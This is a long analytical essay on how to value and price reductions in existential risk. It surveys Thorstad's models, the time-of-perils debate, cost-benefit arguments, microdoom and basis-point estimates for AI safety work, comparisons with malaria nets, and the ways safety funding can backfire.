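| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
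| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, every intervention beats bed nets by a factor of at least ten million. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety beats them, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard data exist. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. When they wrote, Coefficient was spending under $30 million a year on the problem. It now spends far more, so the next billion probably buys less than they assumed.

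### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts the ethics and questions whether humanity will last. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity reaches the end of this century with probability 1 − r, the end of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

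v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad uses a risk of 20% per century, since many people who worry about existential risk give figures of roughly that size for this century. The entire future is then worth 4v, or four times the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it brings this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth:

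fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both cuts are worth 0.1v, and even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v. If we hold the absolute cut fixed instead, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking it off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. People who stress high risk to attract money may therefore be weakening their own case.

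This result is less damaging than it looks, because v is large. If ten billion people live in each century, cutting this century's risk by 1% is worth as much as 100 million lives. At GiveWell's rough price of $5,000 a life, that would justify spending $500 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI is that $1 billion would lower the absolute risk by 0.001 percentage points. At 20% risk per century, that is worth about 500,000 lives, or $2,000 each, which is still better than the $4,000 they use for bed nets. Both calculations crudely treat a life lived as equal to a life saved. But the case for the spending now fails if advocates have overestimated its effect by a factor of a thousand. Thorstad allows that work on existential risk may be quite valuable at present, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

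He also models several ways the future could improve while the risk stays at 20% a century. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, and with the cube, as it might if humanity spread through space in every direction, 60.5v. Without growth, cutting the risk by 10% in *every* century is worth only five-ninths of v. Exponential growth can make the total infinite, but *High risk, low reward* gives a good reason not to rely on it. At 2.1% growth a year, average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

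### The time of perils

Assuming that the risk falls over time changes the estimated value of a small reduction the most. The "time of perils" hypothesis, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but that if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there.

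Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards, and let L be the value of a future that is already safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹L

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety.

If existential risk is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% per century, reaching the safe period is worth 9,999v. A 1% relative cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%, which raises the chance of surviving it by 0.2 percentage points. Since the chance of surviving the next century is 80%, the chance of reaching safety rises by 0.16 points, which is worth about 16v. The same cut is worth 0.01v if the risk stays at 20% forever, so it is worth 1,600 times more under the hypothesis.

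The next table gives the value of a 1% relative cut this century under other assumptions, with risk at 20% throughout the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 1.6v | 0.83v | 0.28v | 0.04v |
| 0.01% | 16v | 8.2v | 2.7v | 0.30v |

Anyone who thinks that existential risk is high now, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, is assuming that the dangerous period will be short and the risk after it very low. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, so they have less reason to put safety ahead of enjoying the time they have left. For the reduction to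 be that valuable, humanity has to be in the first person's position.

Yet people usually think risk is high because technology has become more powerful, and it will presumably become more powerful still, so something else has to bring the risk down. Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will do this, but Thorstad finds few details about how wisdom would reduce risk so much. Others hope for settlements on other planets. These would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century, out of a total of 1 in 6. A Martian colony seems unlikely to survive a hostile AI that had already conquered Earth.

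Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they care less about another holiday and more about staying alive, so a rational society shifts its spending towards safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but they clearly do not do so now. These are decent reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but they do not disprove it. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by making all the other risks manageable.

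### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, goes on to look for errors in published estimates.

One alleged mistake is to measure risk over the whole future instead of in each period. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ is harder to achieve than it sounds if it is a cut in the total risk over a billion years, because it means raising the chance of surviving all ten million centuries by 10⁻⁸. Even to have a chance that small, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century, which is around 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many people give for this century. The present generation can affect the risk in its own century and perhaps a few after it, but it has little control over the rest.

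Another is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a project doesn't reduce. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (now at Coefficient) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the $100 or so that Thorstad uses for the best health charities. He then adds a 20% total risk of extinction per century, so that humanity, if saved from the pandemic, would probably die out from another cause long before the million years were over. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money reduces pandemic risk only in this century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

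If total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, adding background risk leaves the original $18 to $50 almost unchanged. How dangerous one thinks the future is therefore determines whether the correction is enormous or trivial. The disagreement over both alleged mistakes is the time-of-perils dispute again. If the danger passes soon, cutting this century's risk is nearly the same as cutting risk over the whole future, and little background risk is left to ignore.

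The third complaint, about population, doesn't depend on that dispute. Estimates like 10¹⁶ are based on how many people the Earth could support, whereas demographers base theirs on how many children people are likely to have. The world average has fallen from over five per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most rich countries have been below the replacement level of about two for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no catastrophe. With 25 billion future lives, Bostrom's risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth 250 lives instead of 100 million.

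Birth rates might recover if groups that have large families become a growing share of the population, or if technology makes children easier to raise. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't reverse the trend. Still, extrapolating a birth rate over thousands of years is highly speculative, and he invites readers to add their own uncertainty.

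He shows that population matters even for people who expect humanity to settle the stars. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and a project to reduce extinction risk beats a health project if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

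### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

The main reply is that nobody knows which of these models is right. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* suggests a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk. If there is also a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before then, a project that prevents one catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. But when the starting figure is 10¹⁶ lives or more, dividing by 100 barely matters. Similarly, a 1% chance that the population grows to fill the available space keeps a hundredth of the original value.

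We can check this with the earlier example. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the time of perils, in which risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterward, and a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% per century permanently. A 1% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.01v, or about 1.6v. That is a tenth of its value if the time of perils were certain, but 160 times its value if permanent risk were certain. The chance of the time of perils would have to fall below about 1 in 1,600 before that scenario contributed less to the expected value than permanent risk does.

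*Extinction risk and longtermism* explains why such a low probability would be overconfident. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Over 10,000 years, that rate implies less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of survival, which is hard to believe with any confidence, though the rate sounds reasonable over a century. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the annual figure was at least ten times too high. If we give even odds to 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Averaging over different constant risks therefore gives a much longer expected future than assuming the average risk.

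Some dangers also come only once. Nuclear war stays possible as long as countries keep the weapons, but the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people may be a one-time transition. If humanity survives it, such an AI might permanently suppress the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "just my subjective judgement".

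The reply succeeds against the strong version of Thorstad's conclusion, since it would take remarkable confidence to rule out lasting safety at odds of 1,600 to 1. But it also complicates the case for existential-risk work. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that the argument used to be that dangerous technology threatens a large future. It now also includes the claims that the technology, used well, could remove all the other dangers, and that people will then choose to have a lot of children. Many funders will find that less attractive. The 10% version is much easier to defend than the parts of the reply that appeal to small chances of 10⁵⁰⁰ lives or even infinite value, which make nearly any project with a conceivable link to the future look overwhelmingly important.

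If most of the value of reducing existential risk comes from reaching lasting safety, a project that gets humanity through one crisis but leaves it just as exposed to the next is worth less than one that also makes the next crisis less likely.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument about future centuries in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by using the standard cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to things like road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. From Ord's estimates they derive a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

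They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 American lives.
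- The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package therefore passes even without counting benefits to foreigners or future people. This result supports spending up to about $40 billion a year on the package by the US government alone. Shulman and Thornley say that a $1 trillion programme with the same effect would be too expensive on these conservative assumptions unless other countries shared the bill.

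The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That judgement seems plausible, but it is not a measurement. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the package's costs would exceed its benefits under the assumptions above, but not with the department's main value of $11.8 million per death prevented and a 3% discount rate. With those same two figures, their best guess of 0.5 points makes the benefits more than 20 times the costs.

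They prefer this argument in politics partly because the longtermist one would justify excessive sacrifices. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should be willing to cut pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in risk. Voters would soon remove a government that did this. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for extras that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

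A philanthropist can't apply this result directly, because the American government will pay far more to save a life than GiveWell's charities need. Counting everyone in the world, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives, at $80,000 each. Even with a cut of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, about three times what it costs to save one with bed nets. But the best parts of the package may well be much cheaper than the average, and a donor who can find them (or persuade a government to fund the rest) could still save lives for less than bed nets do, even giving no weight to future generations.

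### Is survival the right target?

The arguments so far treat the future as something humanity either gets or loses. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as ensuring that it survives. He expects that if humanity only survives, the future will be a small fraction as good as it could have been.

In *Supplement*, the technical companion to the essays, MacAskill (2026) approximates the value of the future as S × F. S, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for flourishing, is how good the future is on average if humanity survives.

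Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival (S) is 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 20% of the best achievable, so their product is 0.16. Making survival certain raises the product to 0.2, a gain of 0.04. Making the surviving future as good as possible raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.64, which is 16 times as much. An extra percentage point of F is also worth four times as much as one of S. The argument depends on F being lower than S. Someone who thinks that a free and prosperous world with no catastrophes would already be 90% as good as the best possible one would reach the opposite conclusion.

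Thorstad's model fits into this one. S covers only the present century, so extinction risk in later centuries lowers F. If humanity stays at a 20% risk per century, eliminating this century's risk is worth v. Permanently reducing the later risk to 0.01% per century would turn a future worth 4v into one worth thousands of times v, which in MacAskill's terms is an improvement in flourishing.

The main objection to working on flourishing is that nobody knows how to do it. MacAskill concedes much of this in *Introducing Better Futures*, where he says flourishing is larger in scale and more neglected but has "probably lower tractability". In the example above, flourishing loses its whole advantage if the same money closes only a sixteenth as much of the gap in F as of the gap in S, which could easily be the case. People with very different views can agree that a respirator should keep out a virus,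 but they don't agree on what the best future looks like, and it may be impossible to tell whether a change in society's values will make the distant future better or worse. A good institution can also decay within a generation, whereas extinction is permanent without any further effort.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* covers topics including the values given to AI systems, rights for AI, the governance of space and collective decision-making. A donor could fund work on any of these now. To justify choosing one over pandemic preparedness, the donor would need a reason to think its effects will last, for example because it shapes a treaty or constitution that later generations would find hard to undo. MacAskill concludes only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. Since no one knows much about how tractable work on flourishing is, that conclusion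 supports funding research and a few early projects more than moving most of the money.

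## What does it cost to reduce existential risk?

A donor who values humanity's survival at trillions of dollars can still waste a million on a project that hardly affects it. To choose between projects, donors need to estimate how much risk a given sum removes. Published estimates of the cost of the same small reduction range from about $1 million to tens of billions, partly because nobody can measure the reduction and partly because people have been answering different questions.

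### Basis points and microdooms

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% is a reduction of one basis point. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million, and 100 microdooms make a basis point. Because both units are absolute, going from 70% to 69.99% counts the same as going from 10% to 9.99%, although it removes a much smaller share of the risk.

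Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or one microdoom. A $100,000 project that removed a tenth of that risk would cost $100 million per basis point. That may be a good price, but no asteroid project could reduce existential risk by a whole basis point, because the total risk from asteroids is only about a hundredth of one.

Most estimates in microdooms refer to risk over roughly the next century, but some people use the unit for risk over the whole future, a practice Thorstad criticises. Two people can therefore agree about what a project does this decade and still credit it with very different numbers of microdooms.

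### Three questions about price

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) separates three questions a donor might be asking about the price of reducing existential risk by a basis point: what averting the catastrophe is worth, what price would make the work as good as global health charities, and how cheaply anyone can buy the reduction. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned the analysis a few years before it was published.

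Reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a figure that implies people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that rate, a one-basis-point reduction is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $330 billion to the whole country. To match global health charities, which can save a life for about $5,000, the same reduction would have to cost about $4 billion (800,000 × $5,000).

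A donor can't work out what to pay from either figure. If a basis point is available for $50 million, a donor who pays $4 billion for one could have bought 80 with the same money. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones, which were worth at least $6,000 in better mood and productivity but cost less than $500.

Mixing up the questions inflates the price donors will accept. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much people would pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk, one reply gave $100 million to $1 billion, based on a feel for the grants then available. Another gave $3.5 billion, based on the value of saving people alive today, and NunoSempere's own reply at the time was upwards of $70 billion. Coefficient Giving had used $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for a 0.01% reduction. NunoSempere points out that this was apparently a threshold for beating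 global health work, and that a funder with a limited budget should hope to do far better. The Coefficient Giving figure also works out to $25,000 per person alive today, so spending at that rate beats bed nets only if future generations count.

Jones finds that a society would be justified in spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk in most of the scenarios considered, even without giving any weight to future generations. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the optimum over 10 million simulations was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of them, where the risk was negligible or spending didn't reduce it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post that uses Jones's work to argue for over a thousand times more funding, asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy. Jones's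 model assumes an answer, and the case for each additional dollar depends on that assumption.

### One more career

A well-known simple model estimates the effect of adding one person to the field of AI safety. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that an ideal field would have 100,000, and that a field of that size would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. Returns are logarithmic, so a field of *n* people lowers the risk by:

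20% × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(100,000)

One more career, which takes the total from 350 people to 351, therefore adds 20% × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000), which is just under 0.005 percentage points (half a basis point), or about 49 microdooms.

The result is proportional to the 20% and almost exactly inversely proportional to the current workforce. The ideal size hardly matters, even though it sounds like the most speculative input. Raising it to 10 million people only lowers the result to 35 microdooms. The workforce figure is out of date, however, because by 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, including people in policy. With that number, the same formula gives 16 microdooms.

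The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered existential risk by about ten percentage points, and that every later doubling of the field lowers it by another 1.2 points. Someone who doubts this and thinks that even 100,000 people would lower the risk by only two points should expect about five microdooms from one more career.

Other assumptions about how risk reduction is spread across people give different estimates. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk linearly by ten percentage points, each new person contributes about ten microdooms. If the existing 350 have already lowered it by ten points, and a tenth of them did 90% of the work, the average person contributes 286 microdooms but the median person only 31. The median is the better estimate for a recruit who has no reason to expect to be exceptional.

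All these versions put a career well above one microdoom, but their agreement isn't much evidence, since each assumes that the field can lower existential risk by whole percentage points. The logarithmic version falls to one microdoom if the ideal field would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points.

Suppose a career lasts 30 years and costs $100,000 a year, or $3 million in total. If that career averts 49 microdooms, reducing existential risk by one basis point (100 microdooms) costs about $6 million. The estimate rises to about $19 million if 1,100 people already work in the field.

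### Dividing up what the field has achieved

NunoSempere estimates what it costs to reduce existential risk through technical AI safety research by dividing the money spent by a guess at how much risk the whole community has removed so far. The estimate is top-down because one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to have any intuition about.

| Input | Range | High end ÷ low end |
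|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01% to 2% (1 to 200 basis points) | 200 |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 to 7 | 2.3 |

The geometric midpoints of the ranges are roughly $800 million spent and a reduction of 14 basis points, or $57 million per basis point. NunoSempere's simulation, which draws each input from a distribution, gives a median of about $27 million per basis point and a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

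The risk removed so far accounts for about two thirds of the spread (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the number of people accounts for most of the rest. Better salary data would barely narrow the spread. The 2% upper bound on risk removed comes from judgment alone. NunoSempere was sure that the true figure was below 5% and chose 2% as a reasonable maximum. SoGive noted that it might be higher. The workforce range is based on a 2022 count of 100 to 800 people, extended upward to allow for later growth and for relevant research that goes by other names.

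The microdoom model's ten percentage points equal 1,000 basis points, five times the top of NunoSempere's range. The two models therefore disagree mostly about what the existing field has already achieved, and no survey or trial can settle that.

Dividing a total by the number of people also gives only the average person's effect. The next person should add less, as a commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out. With logarithmic returns and 350 people, the next person adds about a sixth as much as the average person, which would raise NunoSempere's median from $27 million to around $160 million. NunoSempere argues that a selective training programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, probably does at least as well as the community's average. That is plausible for MATS, but a donor can't assume it for whatever the next dollar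 funds.

### A floor and a ceiling

NunoSempere also proposes two thresholds that don't depend on knowing what any project achieves.

The lower figure rests on the idea that it would be a good outcome if everyone funding existential-risk work spent all their money and the risk fell to zero. If they had $10 billion and the risk were 20% (2,000 basis points), they would be paying $5 million per basis point, so they should be willing to pay at least that much. NunoSempere uses ranges of $3 billion to $15 billion for the money and 7% to 30% for the risk over roughly the next hundred years, and gets an average of $5.4 million. A project that costs less than this per basis point deserves enthusiastic funding.

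NunoSempere bases the upper threshold on the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organise against a threat like misaligned AI. The estimate assumes that 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. A mid-range estimate is about $32 trillion for 10,000 basis points, or about $3 billion per basis point. NunoSempere admits that a limit on civilisation's spending doesn't strictly bind a small donor, who might care more about the future than governments do. But a method that costs more than this limit per basis point couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world backed it, and NunoSempere treats that as a strong sign of waste.

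| Threshold | Median price per basis point | Mean price | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything, remove all the risk | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically below it |
| Technical AI safety research | $27 million | $94 billion | Fund below it |
| Largest conceivable effort | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | Reject above it |

The headline figures of $5.4 million and $3 billion mix a mean with a median, which matters little for those two estimates. But in the middle row, NunoSempere's simulations give a mean of $94 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median of $27 million, because in a few simulations the field has achieved almost nothing and the price per basis point becomes gigantic. A donor with a fixed sum should average the risk reduction it buys instead of the price. Averaged that way, the same simulations give 0.136 basis points per million dollars,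 or $7.4 million per basis point.

The lower threshold is proportional to the money available, so tripling the money would raise it to about $16 million. NunoSempere reached the $3 billion figure by discounting the roughly $10 billion that Coefficient Giving then had, since not all of it would go to existential risk. Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2026 alone are on course to exceed a third of that $3 billion, so the threshold needs to be recalculated with a current budget before it is used today. A fall in the estimated risk also raises the threshold, because the same money is then spread over fewer basis points. The argument would fail if funders had more money than they needed to remove all the risk.

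The upper threshold is slightly below the $4 billion per basis point at which reducing existential risk does as much good for people alive today as global health spending. A project that reduced existential risk by one basis point for $3.5 billion would be slightly more cost-effective than bed nets, but someone choosing between existential-risk projects should turn it down because it is above the threshold.

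### The comparison with malaria nets

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities calculated how cheap existential-risk work has to be to compete with other causes if one counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Each project in the model costs $100 million and may reduce the risk, increase it or do nothing. For a donor who maximises expected value, a project that reduces the risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or one basis point per $667 million, is ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation.

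We can check this roughly. Eight billion people living for 150 years makes 1.2 trillion years of life, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million years. At a cost of $1 billion, that is 180 years of healthy life per $1,000. Duffy's two scenarios near this level give 188 and 200, compared with 19 for the malaria charity.

If the benefit is proportional to the risk removed, existential-risk work and the nets would be equally cost-effective at about $6.7 billion per basis point. Duffy's least optimistic scenario is close to that price and is slightly less cost-effective than the nets. The result also depends on what existential-risk work is compared with. Based on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer, campaigns against cages average 1,132 years per $1,000, several times more than existential-risk work at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars.

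Rethink Priorities built a more general tool the same year, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which runs simulations using ranges that users enter. NunoSempere quotes its default settings as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". That conversion is wrong because 0.6% is 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million, about 83 times the quoted figure. Correcting the error moves the project from comfortably better than the "fund enthusiastically" threshold to far worse than it.

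Even the corrected cost estimate deserves little weight. The 0.6% comes from a calculation in the comments under Rethink Priorities' introduction to the model, and that calculation left out the chance that the project backfires. A member of the team told readers to put "very little trust" in the default settings for these projects because staff had struggled to agree on them.

The tool has a more basic difficulty with rare successes. By default, each run consisted of 150,000 simulations. If a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, it will do so in only one or two of those simulations on average, and in none of them in more than a fifth of runs. Rethink Priorities found that when the model allowed for a long future, the average result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

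### When safety work does harm

These prices mean little if the work might increase the risk. People who warn that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity are also telling ambitious companies and governments how powerful it could become. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, the circle of writers and researchers who raised early alarms about AI, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose successes then attracted imitators. The top-down model counts only the benefits, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless.

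Suppose a $100 million programme reduces existential risk by one basis point through its research, but has a 20% chance of also speeding up the development of dangerous systems, which would add three basis points. Its expected reduction is 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 basis points, so the cost per basis point rises from $100 million to $250 million. If the chance of speeding up development is one in three, the expected reduction is zero, and at any higher chance the programme increases risk on average.

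Basis points of risk reduction per million dollars is a better unit than price per basis point. The price per basis point approaches infinity as the expected reduction approaches zero, and it becomes negative when a project increases risk, so a list sorted from lowest to highest price would put a harmful project first.

The placeholder settings in the cross-cause model for a large AI project give a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it is good 70% of the time, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. With those numbers, the possibility of harm lowers the expected benefit by only 13%. But this result depends mostly on the assumed size of bad effects. If they were more than 2.3 times as large as good ones, the project's expected value would be negative. In Duffy's scenarios the harm never exceeds the benefit, which Duffy lists among the assumptions that favour existential-risk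 work.

Even when a project reduces risk on average, the range of possible outcomes matters to donors who dislike making things worse. In two of Duffy's scenarios, projects reduce existential risk by an average of about seven basis points per billion dollars. The first project is very likely to help a little. The second has an 80% chance of doing nothing and, if it has any effect, a 45% chance of raising the risk. Under a rule that gives extra weight to the possibility of raising the risk, the first project keeps most of its value, while the second becomes worse than not spending the money.

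NunoSempere offers donors responses such as sticking to research that seems hard to misuse, accepting some chance of harm, or arguing that AI already gets so much attention that a little more can't hurt. The last argument is persuasive about publicity, but it doesn't cover safety research that makes AI systems more useful and so easier to sell. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. That is probably better advice for someone choosing a job than adding another probability to an expected-value estimate.

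### What the estimates can decide

NunoSempere's cost range for AI safety research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, is below the $4 billion at which it would be as cost-effective as global health work, counting only people alive today. Anyone who accepts the inputs can therefore prefer AI safety to bed nets without knowing the cost to within a factor of 100. At the median estimate, the research would have to be more than 150 times less effective than estimated for bed nets to be the better choice. This margin doesn't apply for someone who thinks the field's overall effect so far is zero.

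The same range is useless for choosing between two AI safety organisations because its ends differ by a factor of about 700. Other people's opinions don't narrow it much. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) gathered the funding bars that various people had proposed, whose median is about $460 million per basis point. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought work to slow AI down could easily cost as little as $1 million. Grilo observes that in every case he knows of, somebody guessed the reduction in risk directly.

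Simple mistakes can also produce errors larger than the differences people care about. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which it attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%, which is 33 times as high. Hazem had probably not checked a number that an AI model supplied. Anyone quoting a price per basis point should also give the total cost and the total reduction, so that readers can redo the division.

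Comparisons within a narrow field are more reliable because the least certain input often cancels out. If one fellowship adds 20 researchers to AI safety for $2 million and another adds 10 equally good ones for the same money, the first is twice as cost-effective whether a researcher is worth 5 microdooms or 49. The donor still has to subtract the people who would have joined the field anyway.

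## What can count as evidence when the catastrophe has never happened?

Every estimate of the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point includes a guess about how much risk a project removes. In medicine, researchers could replace the guess with a randomised trial, giving the treatment to a randomly chosen half of a large group and comparing the two halves. Nobody can run such a trial for extinction because there is only one Earth. Even if there were more, a trial would need about 140 million Earths in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that a project had cut the risk from 10% to 9.99%.

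The individual steps in a theory of change are easier to study because they involve events that happen often enough to compare, such as novices attempting laboratory work, applicants being accepted or rejected for fellowships, and legislatures passing or rejecting bills.

### Ten methods

NunoSempere listed ten ways to estimate a project's effect and judged each one while working out how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk.

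| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Direct estimates of the risk removed | With effort | Maybe |
| Asking people how much they value projects relative to each other | Yes | Maybe |
| Estimates of intermediate outputs, such as papers | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes |
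| Other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring projects on a rubric | Yes | No |

When two donors were both essential to a project, each can claim all of its effect. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. With ten contributors, that means knowing the outcome for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of them. NunoSempere's practical substitute is to shrink a claim in proportion to the number of people the result needed.

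Some of the other verdicts are debatable. NunoSempere recommends counting intermediate outputs, but admits that comparing a research paper with a meeting with officials requires judging their relative value, a method NunoSempere gives only a "maybe". The objection to rubrics is that a project with twice the score isn't twice as good. That is true of most checklists, but not of a scale like 80,000 Hours', where two extra points always mean ten times as much.

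The verdicts on trials and natural experiments are too harsh for a donor who wants to test one link in a theory of change. NunoSempere accepts that a trial could test an intermediate outcome, but expects samples to be too small in practice. That worry is fair for treaty lobbying, but much less so for activities that hundreds of people take part in.

### A trial with 153 novices

Arguments for funding biosecurity often include the claim that AI models will let untrained people make dangerous viruses. Models do well on written virology tests, but those tests don't involve keeping cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with physical tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

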